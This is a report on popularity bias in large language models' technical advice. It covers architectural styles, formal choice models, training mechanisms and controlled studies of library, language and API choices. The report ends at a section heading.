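# Popularity bias in the technical recommendations of large language models

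## What popularity bias is, and when a popular choice is the wrong one

Popularity bias is a tendency to choose widely used options more often than their fit to the project justifies. This report is about that tendency in large language models, which are programs trained on a very large collection of writing and code to predict the next piece of text. Developers ask these models which database to use or how to divide a system into parts, or ask them to build the whole system, and each answer settles technical questions that will affect the project for years.

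A model learns to give technical advice as part of its general training. In pretraining, the first stage, it learns to continue documentation, tutorials, forum answers and public code. Post-training then shapes its answers with worked examples, human preferences or automatic rewards. When a developer asks for advice, the model produces a likely answer given the question and whatever project context it has. It may compare the alternatives in writing, but the procedure doesn't require this. A coding agent, which is a language model that reads a project, edits files and runs commands, often just adds a line that loads a particular library, without giving any advice. A model's stated recommendation is the option it names when asked, and its revealed choice is the option it uses when it writes the code.

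### What the models choose between

A library is ready-made code that a program calls to do a particular job. NumPy, for example, does arithmetic on large arrays of numbers in Python programs. A framework, by contrast, supplies the skeleton of an application and calls the code that the developer writes to fill it in. A design pattern is a named, reusable solution to a recurring problem in code, such as Singleton, which ensures that a program creates only one object of a certain kind. A modelling notation is a language of diagrams or text for describing a system, and the best-known example is UML, the Unified Modeling Language.

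An architectural style is the overall way a system is divided and connected. It is usually the hardest of these choices to reverse. A developer can often replace a small library in an afternoon, but changing the style affects most of the code and how the team releases it.

### Monoliths, modular monoliths and microservices

The survey chapter *Microservices: yesterday, today, and tomorrow* (2016) defines a monolith as an application "whose modules cannot be executed independently". In practice, the team builds and releases one program, usually with one database. Lewis and Fowler's essay *Microservices* (2014) lists the advantages: a developer can run and test the whole application on a laptop, and the team can handle more traffic by running several copies. The drawbacks grow with the system. A small change requires releasing the whole application again, the team cannot scale a busy part without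 scaling the rest, and the boundaries between modules tend to blur.

Microservices split an application into small services that each run as a separate process, communicate over a network and usually keep their own data. A team can release or scale one service without changing the others, and the boundaries between services are harder to breach by accident. But calls within one program become slower network calls, and moving a responsibility from one service to another becomes awkward. Keeping data consistent is even harder. A monolith can change two records in a single transaction, so that either both changes happen or neither does. Services with separate databases generally have to tolerate a period when their records disagree, then repair them afterwards.

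In *Exploring the Pros and Cons of Monolithic Applications versus Microservices*, Krug, Chanin and Sales (2024) counted how often 26 academic papers mention various drawbacks of microservices. Operational complexity came up 20 times, the initial cost of adoption 12 times and data consistency 11 times. These counts measure how often researchers raise a problem, not how much harm it does.

The modular monolith falls between the two. *Towards a Progressive Scalability for Modular Monolith Applications* (Carvalho, Bezerra and Fook, 2025) describes it as a system that runs as a single process but consists of modules that developers can change and test independently. It keeps the monolith's simple releases and fast internal calls, and if the modules stay well separated, the team can later turn one into a service. *Modular Monolith* (Su and Li, 2024) reviewed 64 practitioner sources and found four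 organisations that had picked this style over microservices, including Shopify, which had considered microservices for its very large codebase, and the payroll company Gusto, whose developers reasoned that a badly placed boundary between services would take far more work to fix. The style's weakness is that little stops a hurried developer from reaching across a module boundary. Research on it is also at an early stage, and *Modular Monolith Architecture in Cloud Environments*, a systematic review of 15 studies, found no agreed definition and few performance tests.

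Experienced practitioners mostly advise starting simple. Fowler (2015), in *Microservice Premium*, argues that most software systems should be monolithic applications with good internal modularity, because the extra work of running many services is worthwhile only when a system is too complex to manage as a monolith. Sam Newman, who wrote a standard book on microservices, recommends the same default in Fowler and Newman (2020), *When to Use Microservices (And When Not To!)*.

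This advice is given with more confidence than the evidence supports. In *Monolith First*, Fowler (2015) admits to relying on a few anecdotes and reports the opposing view that starting with services teaches a team early how to work with them. In *From Microservice to Monolith*, Su, Li and Taibi (2024) found only four documented cases of organisations returning to a monolith. The most quoted is a monitoring service at Amazon Prime Video, which cut its infrastructure cost by over 90%, but this was one component with an unusual workload. Netflix, by contrast, runs more than a thousand microservices with evident success. In *Balancing Microservices and Monolithic Architectures*, Nuthalapati (2026) accepts microservices from the outset if a team knows that traffic will be very large and uneven, or if parts of the system have sharply different security or availability needs. Even then, the team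 has to draw the boundaries between services correctly the first time.

### A booking tool for 200 people

Suppose five developers with no operations staff are building an internal tool that 200 employees will use to book meeting rooms. They ask a model for an architecture, and it recommends microservices, as models too often do, with separate services for rooms, bookings, user accounts and notifications.

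Fowler (2014), in *Microservice Prerequisites*, says a team must be able to do three things before it considers microservices: set up a new server within hours, detect faults quickly through monitoring, and release software rapidly through a largely automated process. The five developers would have to take time from the booking tool to do all of this operations work.

The team cannot use most of the benefits of microservices. Newman's three main reasons for adopting them are releasing parts independently without downtime, isolating sensitive data, and letting teams work without constant coordination. An office tool can go down for ten minutes in the evening, and five people in one team can coordinate by talking. Isolating data might matter, but nothing in the request suggests that it does. The tool also has only 200 users in total, and Nuthalapati cites performance tests in which systems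 without thousands of simultaneous users had little to gain from splitting, and in which a monolith beat the equivalent microservices on a single machine.

The split would also create a new problem. If a manager closes a room for repairs just as somebody books it, a single database can settle the conflict in one transaction. With rooms and bookings in separate services, the developers would have to write code that detects the conflict later and cancels the booking.

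A modular monolith is the better fit, with rooms, bookings, accounts and notifications as modules of one program. That would change if the company already had a platform team that runs services for everybody, or if the tool were the first piece of a product meant for thousands of customers. Team size alone is not enough to decide, since Fowler has come across a team of four that ran 200 services.

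### Why popularity is usually good evidence

The same five developers would be sensible to pick a popular web framework. Many other teams have already run into its faults and reported them. Its documentation is probably good, answers to common questions are easy to find, and the company's next hire may already know it. A model also tends to write better code for technologies that are common in its training text, which helps teams that use a model to write code.

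Developers reason this way themselves. In *A Qualitative Study on the Implementation Design Decisions of Developers* (2023), participants valued community support because it keeps a library maintained and produces tutorials and forum answers that help newcomers learn it faster. One called a package's popularity critical for judging its reliability and long-term support. In *What are the characteristics of highly-selected packages?* (2022), surveyed users of npm, the main package collection for JavaScript, rated documentation, download counts and stars (public bookmarks on the code-hosting site GitHub) among the important factors in choosing a package.

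Fit means how well an option serves the stated and implied needs of one project, and it includes all these support and hiring benefits that popularity brings. A model that recommends the popular framework to the booking team for these reasons shows no bias. A model also shows no bias if it falls back on a common option when it has little information about a project, provided that option is the best guess across the projects the question could be about.

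But the benefits of popularity probably level off. A library with a million users already has most of the bug reports, tutorials and job candidates that a team of five could use, and a rival with ten million users offers them little more. If a model strongly favours the rival, these benefits cannot explain much of the preference.

### A model of the choice

A small formula makes the distinction exact. Let *c* be the context, meaning the project and everything that bears on it, and let *o* be one of the options. The probability that a model chooses *o* is then

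P(*o* | *c*) ∝ exp( *a* × fit(*o*, *c*) + *b* × log popularity(*o*) )

where the sign ∝ means "proportional to": dividing each option's value by the sum over all the options turns the values into probabilities. The number *a* measures how strongly fit guides the choice, and *b* measures any further pull from popularity. Since fit already includes the practical benefits of being popular, a positive *b* counts popularity a second time. Popularity bias means *b* above zero.

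Economists and software researchers have long used equations of this kind to model human decisions. *A Methodology for Analyzing Uptake of Software Technologies Among Developers* (2019) applied choice models to the technologies that developers adopt. Its predictors included how widely a technology was deployed and how well it was supported.

For two options, the formula gives the odds of choosing option 1 over option 2 as exp(*a* × difference in fit) × (ratio of popularity)^*b*. For the booking tool, suppose the modular monolith has a fit of 8 and microservices a fit of 4, microservices are 20 times as popular, and *a* is 1. These numbers are invented to show how the formula behaves.

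| *b* | Probability of choosing microservices | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.07 |
| 1 | 27% | 1.07 |
| 2 | 88% | 3.52 |

The loss in the last column is the best available fit minus the fit of the chosen option. Choosing microservices here loses 8 − 4 = 4 points, and the expected loss is those 4 points multiplied by the probability of that choice. At a *b* of about 1.3, the effect of a twentyfold lead in popularity equals the four-point gap in fit, and above that, microservices becomes the more likely choice.

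Popularity bias and loss can each occur without the other. A large *b* causes no loss on projects where the popular option is also the best one, so a test made up of such projects would never reveal the bias. Loss can still be large when *b* is zero, because a model with a small *a* chooses almost at random. The user bears the loss, and *b* describes one possible cause of it.

Measuring *b* is difficult for two reasons. The first is that the formula uses actual fit, which a model can misjudge. If its training text contains a thousand success stories about microservices and few about modular monoliths, it may overrate microservices. Its choices would then show a positive *b* even if it chose only by its own estimate of fit. The result for the five developers is the same either way, but the remedy may differ, because better information could correct a misjudgement but might not change a habit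 of favouring popular options.

The other difficulty is deciding what to count as popularity. Downloads and stars are imperfect measures of a package's popularity, and architectural styles don't have even those. Felisberto (2024) calls microservices a frequent default choice in *The trade-offs between Monolithic vs. Distributed Architectures*, and the thesis *Beyond the Hype* (2026) describes them as the default at industry conferences. Neither shows that most running systems use microservices. Teams rarely give talks about an ordinary monolith that works. For a model that learns from text, prominence in writing may matter more than the number of systems in use, and anyone measuring *b* has to state which of the two they are using.

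### Three kinds of error

Bad recommendations of popular technology come in three forms, which call for different evidence.

A model can ignore a stated constraint. The booking team writes that it has no operations staff, and the model proposes four services anyway. This is the easiest error to establish, because the request contains the fact that rules the option out. Proposing four services would not be an error if the model dealt with the constraint, for instance by showing that a hosting company could do the operations work at a price the team can afford.

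A model can also fill a gap in the request with a default instead of asking. For example, if the team writes only "build us a room-booking tool", the model may choose an architecture without finding out who will run it. Such gaps are common. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman et al., 2025) cites earlier research showing that developers often leave libraries out of their prompts, and that many end users lack the expertise to judge a model's choice of programming language. Using a default can be reasonable, since users don't want to answer ten questions to get a twenty-line script. It becomes an error when the missing fact could reverse the choice and a wrong choice would be hard to undo, as is often the case with architecture.

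A popular component can also be the wrong choice because the project does not need it at all. A model might add Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, to the booking tool when one machine would do. The options in the formula therefore have to include "add nothing", which is easy to forget because it has no downloads, stars or tutorials. Twist and colleagues found a possible instance on a large scale. They gave eight models a set of Python tasks, and NumPy appeared in responses to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution does not use it. That figure probably overstates the error, because a solution can differ from the reference and still be reasonable. The main prompt also told the models to use some external library, although their preferences were similar under other wordings. In a clearer but much rarer case from the same study, the model Qwen-2.5-Coder loaded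 TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, in 1 of 100 responses when asked for the initial code of a database project.

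## How training could turn common text into a preference

In pretraining, a model reads a passage up to some point and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Training then adjusts the model to reduce a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually follows. The average penalty over many passages is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. Suppose that in passages resembling "for a small web application in Python, I would use", 60% name one framework next, 30% name a second and 10% name a third. The best predictor gives the frameworks those same probabilities, whatever their merits. In the formula given earlier, such a model has an *a* of zero and a *b* of one, if popularity means prominence in writing.

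The rest of the prompt can shift these shares. By Bayes' rule,

P(*o* | *c*) ∝ P(*o*) × P(*c* | *o*)

The first factor is how often writers choose option *o* overall, and the second is how often those who choose it describe circumstances like *c*. A request that mentions very tight response times raises the probability of C++, because people who write about C++ often mention response times. Mentioning five developers and 200 office users may change the probabilities of different architectures much less. If writers seldom give such details, whichever architecture they describe, the second factor is about the same for every option and the ranking depends on overall frequency. Even a perfect predictor learns only what people in those circumstances chose, which may not be what served them best.

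Training may also make a model favour common items out of proportion to their frequency. *LLM Biases* (2026) analyses an attention head, a part of the network that weighs how much each earlier token matters for the next one. Frequent items gain a modest lead in the first steps of training, and the exponential function in the attention head then makes that lead disproportionately large. The analysis covers systems that recommend items from a user's history, so it offers only a possible mechanism for bias in technology advice.

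### What public text leaves out

In *How AI Coding Agents Actually Choose Your Stack*, Ong attributes the lead of React, a library for building web interfaces, to its many public repositories, forum answers, blog posts and tutorials. Most such texts record a choice when somebody makes it or soon after. A tutorial ends when the application runs. A team that presents its new architecture at a conference is usually still pleased with it, and if it abandons the design three years later, it has little reason to write about that.

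This is a form of survivorship bias, the error of judging from only the cases that remain visible. Suppose 100 small teams adopt microservices, and 40 do well while 60 regret it. If 30 of the satisfied teams and 5 of the others publish something, a reader of all 35 accounts sees a success rate of 86%, when the true rate is 40%. These numbers are invented, and the argument rests more on reasoning than on measurement. Su, Li and Taibi found only four documented returns to a monolith, which fits the argument but would fit equally well if few teams ever needed to return.

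Issue trackers list the faults of popular libraries in detail, and the academic literature contains repeated warnings about the operational burden of microservices, so a model can recite the drawbacks of a popular option. Public text contains far fewer accounts that give a team's size, traffic and skills, its choice, and the outcome some years later. A model would need such accounts to learn which projects should avoid the option because of those drawbacks.

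### Cut-off dates

A model's training text stops at its knowledge cut-off date. The model cannot recommend a library that appeared later unless it searches the web or the prompt describes the library. Some models are now released soon after their cut-off. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page gives a cut-off of June 2026 and a release date of 1 September 2026, and Anthropic lists the same cut-off for the later Fable 5.2.

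A model's choices are less current than its cut-off date suggests, because people have had only two months to write about a library released two months before the cut-off, and perhaps ten years to write about its rival. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured a similar lag in library versions in *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*. They gave ten models 1,000 programming tasks from the forum Stack Overflow and asked for a version number with each library. The choices clustered on a narrow band of popular releases, 9 to 31 months older than each model's own cut-off. Many of these releases had known security flaws, and in 72% to 91% of cases the flaws were public before the cut-off, so the cut-off explains few of these bad choices. Versions are a fairly clean test because a project seldom has a reason to want the vulnerable release, but choosing an old version of a library matters less than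 choosing the wrong library.

Repeating outdated patterns from training text can also break code. In an example from *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), GPT-5.2 wrote a program that looks up documents before answering questions. The program failed to run, mostly because it tried to load modules from outdated locations. Libraries such as LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models, often move their modules, and older text still shows the old locations.

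Users don't always allow for a model's training cut-off. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) describes six conversations in which people asked for the latest version of a library as though the model were up to date. In three of them, the model mentioned its cut-off but still made suggestions.

Newer models move to newer tools. Ong reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, shifted from Prisma to Drizzle for database access and from Jest to Vitest for testing. Total frequency alone does not easily explain this, since the older tools have been around longer and probably still appear in more text overall. Recent text may carry extra weight in training, or post-training may have introduced the newer tools. Ong's data on the agents' choices cannot distinguish between these explanations.

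### Raters who prefer familiar text

Many developers of language models ask people to compare or rate answers, train a second model to predict those ratings, and then tune the language model to produce answers that the second model rates highly. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that this process favours conventional answers because the raters do. They cite psychological research in which people preferred familiar and easily processed material and believed it more readily.

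Their derivation starts by splitting the reward for an answer into two parts:

reward = quality + *α* × log *p*₀

Here *p*₀ is the probability the pretrained model gives to the answer, used as a measure of how typical the text is, and *α* is the strength of the raters' typicality bias. If *α* is above zero, raters score the more typical of two equally good answers higher.

Tuning then maximises the average reward minus *β* times a measure of how far the model has moved from its pretrained probabilities. The penalty keeps the model from drifting into strange text that happens to score well. This problem has a known solution, in which the tuned probability *p* is proportional to *p*₀ × exp(reward / *β*). Putting in the two-part reward gives

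*p* ∝ *p*₀^(1 + *α*/*β*) × exp(quality / *β*)

If raters are unbiased, *α* is zero and the exponent on the pretrained probability stays at one. A positive *α* raises the exponent above one, which widens the gap between common and rare answers.

Suppose the three frameworks with pretrained shares of 60%, 30% and 10% are equal in quality, and *α* equals *β*, so the power is 2. The squares of the shares are 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, which add up to 0.46. Dividing each square by this sum gives about 78%, 20% and 2%. The most common framework was six times as likely as the rarest before tuning and is 36 times as likely after it.

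This hurts the user only when a rarer option is better. Suppose the third framework suits a project so well that its quality term is ten times that of the others. With unbiased raters, the model would choose it 53% of the time. With a power of 2, the model would choose it only 18% of the time and the most common framework 65% of the time, even though training rewards quality equally in both cases.

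Stronger tuning does not remove the effect. A smaller *β* lets the model move further from its pretrained probabilities and increases the weight on quality, 1/*β*, but it also increases the power on *p*₀. That power divided by the weight on quality is *α* + *β*, which is the ratio of *b* to *a* in the earlier formula if pretrained probability tracks popularity. As *β* shrinks towards zero, this ratio falls towards *α* but not below it. With an *α* of 0.5, a tenfold lead in pretrained probability will always outweigh a quality gap of up to 0.5 × log 10, or about 1.15 points of reward.

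*Verbalized Sampling* tests whether *α* is positive using HelpSteer, a public collection of rated answers. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, the more typical answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimated *α* was 0.57 using one pretrained model to measure typicality and 0.65 using another.

These estimates support the direction of the effect more than its size. They use the average log-probability per token and HelpSteer's own rating scale, so they can't be used directly in the formula with another developer's *β*. Even when two answers are equally correct, the more typical one may be clearer or better organised, and raters would then be right to prefer it. Finally, HelpSteer covers general requests, and a rater reading a database recommendation usually can't see how the project turns out.

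*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that training on worked examples could leave a model's answers either too uniform or too varied, depending on the model and the data. By contrast, the paper links training on human preferences to a loss of variety, and notes that collecting more preference data would not correct a bias that the raters share.

### Rewards from automatic checks

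Coding models also learn from rewards that don't depend on human judgment, such as whether a program passes its tests. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of training with small models they built from scratch, so they knew everything in the pretraining text. The text included sets of worked mathematical solutions in distinct formats. When the researchers then rewarded correct answers to school mathematics problems, the models soon wrote nearly everything in a single format.

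Training with rewards usually moved a model to the format with the most accurate answers, even where that format was not the most common. One pretrained model wrote 62% of its solutions in one format and 28% in another, and the rewards moved it to the second, more accurate format. But after the researchers doubled the amount of text in the first format, a new model settled on that format despite its lower accuracy, and ended up worse at the task.

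*Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) reports a more hopeful result. The researchers taught a small model to solve arithmetic puzzles by working either forward from the start or backward from the result. Each method suits one type of puzzle, but the worked examples used the methods at random, and at first the model did too. Rewards for correct answers then taught it to match the method to the puzzle, which brought its accuracy to at least 95% on both types. Accuracy was still nearly perfect when nine in ten of the practice puzzles were of one type. Models that had seen only one method improved on the puzzles suited to that method and made essentially no progress on the rest.

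Rewards can undo a model's habit of choosing the common option, provided that the model has learned the alternative and the reward depends on choosing well. The second condition is hard to meet for technical advice. A room-booking tool can pass the same tests whether it is built as one program or as four services, so a reward based only on passed tests would not favor the simpler design. A developer could also reward low running costs or ease of maintenance, but would first have to measure them for many kinds of project.

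### What low sampling temperature adds

After training, sampling temperature controls how a model turns its probabilities into one answer. The software divides each log-probability by the temperature *T*, which is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescaling. At a temperature of 1, the model samples from its original probabilities. At 0.5, it squares and rescales them before sampling, and at 0 it always picks the most likely token.

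The table continues the three-framework example. Its last column shows how often the model picks the third framework when that framework's quality term is ten times that of the others.

| | First | Second | Third | Third, if much better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased raters, temperature 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 53% |
| Biased raters (*α* = *β*), temperature 1 | 78% | 20% | 2% | 18% |
| Biased raters (*α* = *β*), temperature 0.5 | 94% | 6% | 0.1% | 7% |

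Typicality bias and low temperature have similar effects when all options are equally good, but not when one is better. Typicality bias always favors the common option, while low temperature favors whichever option is already most likely. With unbiased raters, lowering the temperature to 0.5 would raise the probability of the much better third framework from 53% to 69%. The calculation also assumes that a single token decides the choice. Real answers have many tokens, and an early sentence about scaling can determine the architecture before the model names it.

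Raising the temperature may do little to restore variety. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested prompts for which every option should come up equally often. Post-trained models gave the same option in more than 94% of calls. On some prompts, the gap in log-probability between the preferred option and its rival was over 14, or odds of more than a million to one. A temperature of 2 would halve the gap but still leave odds of about 1,100 to one. The paper attributes this loss of variety to post-training.

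### Extra training text about one tool

Almost all studies of technology choice observe a finished model. In *BiasBusters*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) also changed the training text and measured how the model's choices changed. They studied how models pick among APIs, here meaning online services that a program can call, for example to get a weather forecast or translate a sentence. They assembled ten groups of five APIs that do the same job, and for each group they wrote 100 requests that any of the five could answer. Seven models then chose an API for each request. Because models tend to favour whatever comes first in a list, the researchers ran each request five times, with a different API at the top each time.

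The measure of bias is the total variation distance from an even split,

*δ* = ½ × Σ |*P*ᵢ − 1/5|

where *P*ᵢ is the share of choices that go to API *i*. It is 0 for a perfectly even split and 0.8 for a model that always picks the same one. The seven models averaged between 0.25 and 0.37, so a quarter to a third or more of their choices would have to move to make the split even. Most of the newer models favoured the same APIs.

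Blankenstein and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B further on about 3.5 million tokens of invented blog posts, guides and release notes that repeatedly mentioned one API for identifying languages. The API's share of choices within its group rose from 0.6% to 12.2% after a third of the training, and to 12.8% by the end.

This test is direct evidence that exposure alone can change a model's choice, since the API and the requests stayed the same. But even after training on millions of tokens about the API, the model chose it less than 20% of the time, the share it would have had in an even split. The test covered only one API and one fairly small model, and the added text repeated the API's description much more densely than ordinary writing would. It doesn't show how much of the preference for, say, a widely used database comes from exposure.

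Other results in the study suggest that the wording of the prompt influences the model's choice. The best predictor of choice was how closely an API's description matched the request, and scrambling descriptions changed choices more reliably than scrambling names. But the seven features measured explained less than 40% of the variation for any model. An API's age, a rough proxy for how long text about it has been accumulating, had a weak negative correlation with choice that could easily be due to chance. Raising the temperature from 0 to 2 slightly lowered GPT-3.5's combined score for API and position bias, from 0.350 to 0.285.

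In the proposed remedy, a small model lists the APIs that can do the job, and ordinary software picks one of them at random. In a test with 1,000 requests, the model almost never listed an unsuitable API, but it missed about 11% of the suitable ones. This works well for interchangeable services. It would be a poor way to choose a database or an architecture, because one workable option fits the project better than the others, and a random pick would ignore the support and hiring benefits of a popular choice.

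### Comparing training text with answers

*Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (Abdallah, Ali and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea that models handle common things better to work published in 2023 by Kandpal and colleagues and by Mallen and colleagues. They found that models recall facts about well-known subjects more accurately than facts about obscure ones. Recent studies can go further because a few developers publish their training text in full. The main example is the OLMo family of open models, and some of their training text is available as Dolma.

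Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, counted how often 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products appeared in 7.4 trillion tokens of OLMo's training text. They then asked OLMo, pair by pair, which was more popular. The ranking from the larger of two models had a correlation of 0.795 with the counts, where 1 would be a perfect match. Wikipedia page views had a slightly lower correlation with the same counts, 0.755.

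The high figure is partly due to how the names were selected. For each type, the researchers kept the 200 rarest and the 200 most common names from a larger sample, and almost any measure of fame would separate those two groups. The correlation was 0.51 among the common names alone and 0.31 among the rare ones. More importantly, the researchers asked which name is more popular, so a correct answer shows knowledge of the world rather than bias. The study shows that a model retains usable information about how often a name appeared in its training data. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) makes a related comparison between Dolma and OLMo 2, and attributes differences in how the model handles logically equivalent facts to how often the names in them occur.

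Abdallah and colleagues tested whether models rely on familiarity when they should choose on merit, using factual questions with four possible answers. They kept each question and its right answer fixed and varied how famous the wrong answers were, measuring fame by visits to Wikipedia. Their most striking figures are weak evidence because, in the hardest setting, every wrong answer is more famous than the right one. Any mistake therefore counts as a choice of the popular option, and a strong correlation between popularity and error follows largely from the design.

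The changes in accuracy are more informative. When the wrong answers were very famous names instead of randomly chosen ones, Claude 4.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 58.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 62.8% to 55.4%. Several smaller models barely changed, and Gemma-2-9b improved, perhaps because a world-famous name that has little to do with the question is easy to rule out. Fame therefore seems to mislead some models on some questions, by a moderate amount. In another setting, where the right answer was "None of the above", models chose it 11% of the time and the most famous name 34% of the time. This resembles the error of adding a popular component to a project that needs none, although models may avoid "None of the above" for other reasons too.

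### The missing link

None of these corpus studies counts databases, frameworks or architectural styles in a model's training text and compares the counts with what the same model recommends. Studies of technology choice mostly use commercial models, whose developers don't disclose their training data, and infer the cause from the behaviour. Ong, for instance, calls training data the "biggest driver" of what coding agents choose, on the grounds that the published instructions for Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex name no frameworks and that rewording a request left the choice the same about 76% of the time. Both facts suggest that the preference is in the model itself, but they don't show whether it came from the frequencies in pretraining text or from later tuning.

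How often a language appears in training text probably doesn't fully explain how often models use it. Twist and colleagues note that models write Python more often than its share of public code would suggest. They suppose that model developers either favour Python when selecting training text or encourage it in post-training, but they could not check this because developers do not publish the mixture of their training data.

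Researchers may be able to estimate some of the missing counts. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) describes a method that predicts how often a term occurred in training from a model's internal representation of it. A predictor built on OLMo also worked on another model without any counts from that model's training text. The method requires access to these internal representations, which the developers of the leading commercial models keep private. Researchers don't need to estimate the counts for OLMo. They could count the mentions of competing libraries in its training text, ask the model to choose among them for projects where experts have judged the fit, and run this test before and after post-training.

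## Controlled tests of language, library and cloud choices

In a controlled test, researchers send several models the same request, leave one technical choice open and count what the models pick. Because the request is identical, differences in project history can't explain the results. But a short request rarely gives enough detail to settle which choice is right, which limits what these tests can prove about bias.

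Much of the evidence on languages and libraries comes from a study by Twist and colleagues, which first appeared in March 2025 and was finalized in July 2026. They tested eight models: GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5-turbo, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Haiku, and four open models from Meta, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek. The newest model dates from November 2024. They sent each request in a new session with default settings.

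### Python libraries

The library test used BigCodeBench, a public collection of Python tasks with reference solutions. The researchers kept 525 tasks whose descriptions did not name a library that the solution uses. Each model answered each task three times, and a library counted as used on a task if any answer imported it.

Every model used the same three libraries most often: NumPy, pandas (for tables of data) and Matplotlib (for charts). The models rarely used newer rivals. They used pandas, which dates from 2010, on 58% of tasks, but never used Polars, a 2020 library for similar work that was gaining GitHub stars twice as fast. They used Matplotlib on 57% of tasks and its rival Plotly on one task.

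The 58% figure seems to combine all eight models, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which used pandas most often, imported it on 49% of tasks. The benchmark's human-written reference solutions use it on 44%. The models therefore share a strong preference for pandas, but most of their use of it matches those solutions.

The evidence of overuse is better for NumPy. Twist and colleagues write in their abstract that its use is unnecessary "in up to 45% of cases", which is easy to misread as 45% of all tasks. The table, calculated from the study's counts, shows where the figure comes from.

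| Model | Tasks where it used NumPy | Of these, reference lacks NumPy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 340 | 152 | 45% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 371 | 165 | 44% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 325 | 143 | 44% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 314 | 133 | 42% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 303 | 122 | 40% |
| Mistral-7B | 243 | 94 | 39% |
| DeepSeek-LLM | 206 | 76 | 37% |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder | 238 | 83 | 35% |

For the model with the highest share, 45% of the tasks where the model used NumPy had a reference solution without NumPy. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 152 tasks are 29% of the 525 tasks.

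Even this probably overstates needless use, because other solutions can be reasonable and because a model had three chances to load NumPy where the reference had one. DeepSeek-LLM used NumPy on fewer tasks than the 220 where the reference solutions use it, though often on different ones. The models also don't overuse every popular library. All eight used scikit-learn, a very common machine-learning library, on fewer tasks than the reference solutions did.

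Each model used 32 to 39 distinct libraries, out of the thousands available for Python. Twist and colleagues also see a lack of diversity here, but the reference solutions use only 34 libraries, so the narrow range may come from the tasks.

A more serious objection is that the main prompt required an external library. One task asks for the averages of lists of random integers. Python can compute these without an external library, but a model that loads NumPy is following the prompt.

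The researchers answered this objection by repeating the test on GPT-4o-mini and Qwen-2.5-Coder with three other wordings. One made external libraries optional, one did not mention them, and one asked for Python's built-in library alone "unless strictly necessary". Only the third wording clearly reduced the use of external libraries, and those the models still loaded came from the same familiar set. *How Robust are LLM-Generated Library Imports?* (2025) also found that external libraries made up 52% to 59% of the libraries that six models loaded when answering questions from Stack Overflow.

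### Starting a new project

Benchmark tasks are small, so the researchers also asked the models for the "initial python code" for five projects: a database application, a neural network, a distributed computing project, a web scraper and a web server. Each model answered each request 100 times.

For the web server, 88% of responses used the framework Flask, which dates from 2010, and 9% used FastAPI, which dates from 2018 and had recently been growing much faster. The models differed widely. Claude 3.5 Sonnet used FastAPI 48% of the time and Flask 39%, while five of the eight models always used Flask. The two Claude models, which produced nearly all the FastAPI code, also had the latest knowledge cut-off of the eight, July 2024. That fits the idea that models lag behind current practice, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also one of the most capable models in the test.

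Nothing in the request makes Flask a wrong choice for the web server. The case against it depends on growth in GitHub stars, which Twist and colleagues use to find promising alternatives. A new library can gain stars quickly because developers are curious about it, and a mature one can gain few because everybody who needs it already has it, so star growth doesn't show which library suits a particular server. The researchers accept that stars are an imperfect measure, but chose them because the figures are easy to interpret and available for every library compared. They suggest that later studies add downloads and the number of projects that depend on each library.

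Stars also don't predict what the models chose for distributed computing (spreading work across several machines). The models used Dask in 52% of responses, Ray in 16% and Celery in 0.4%, even though Ray and Celery both had more stars than Dask and were gaining them faster. Celery is also the oldest of the three. If stars measure popularity, the models preferred the least popular option. Dask may be more prominent in tutorials about data analysis in Python, or the models may have judged it a better fit for a vague request. The study's results don't distinguish between these explanations.

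### Python where speed matters

To test the choice of programming language, the researchers took up to 200 problems from each of six public collections and removed any that named a language. Depending on the model, 90% to 97% of the problems received at least one solution in Python.

That is a strong default to Python, but Python is a sensible language for a short exercise, and two of the six collections have reference solutions only in Python. The models also responded to hints. On problems taken from comments in Java code, both Claude models used Java more often than Python, even though the problems did not mention Java.

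The harder test consisted of five projects for which Twist and colleagues considered Python a poor choice:

- a high-performance web server for many simultaneous requests
- a cross-platform application with a graphical interface
- a low-latency trading platform
- a high-performance library for running tasks in parallel
- a command-line program for system-level work

Python usually runs heavy computation more slowly than compiled languages such as C++ and Rust, and its standard version has long prevented threads from running Python code in parallel. Each of the eight models wrote initial code for each project 100 times, and none ever used Rust.

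Python was the most used language in 23 of the 40 project-model pairs (five projects, eight models), which is the study's often quoted 58%. A pair counts the same whether the model used Python in all 100 responses or in barely half, so the figure is not the share of responses written in Python. For the trading platform, for instance, Mistral-7B used Python in 53% of its responses and no identifiable language in the rest.

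Of the five projects, the trading platform is where the models erred most clearly. The request explicitly required short delays, yet seven of the eight models mostly wrote Python, and five of those seven wrote nothing else. The eighth, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, used Java 63% of the time and C++ 30%.

The graphical application is much weaker evidence. The request doesn't mention speed, and although the researchers argue for C or C++, many developers would choose JavaScript or Dart. The absence of Rust is weak evidence by itself, since C++ or Go would also have suited several of the projects. A team that asks for "initial code" may want a quick prototype, and Python is good for that.

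### What models recommend and what they write

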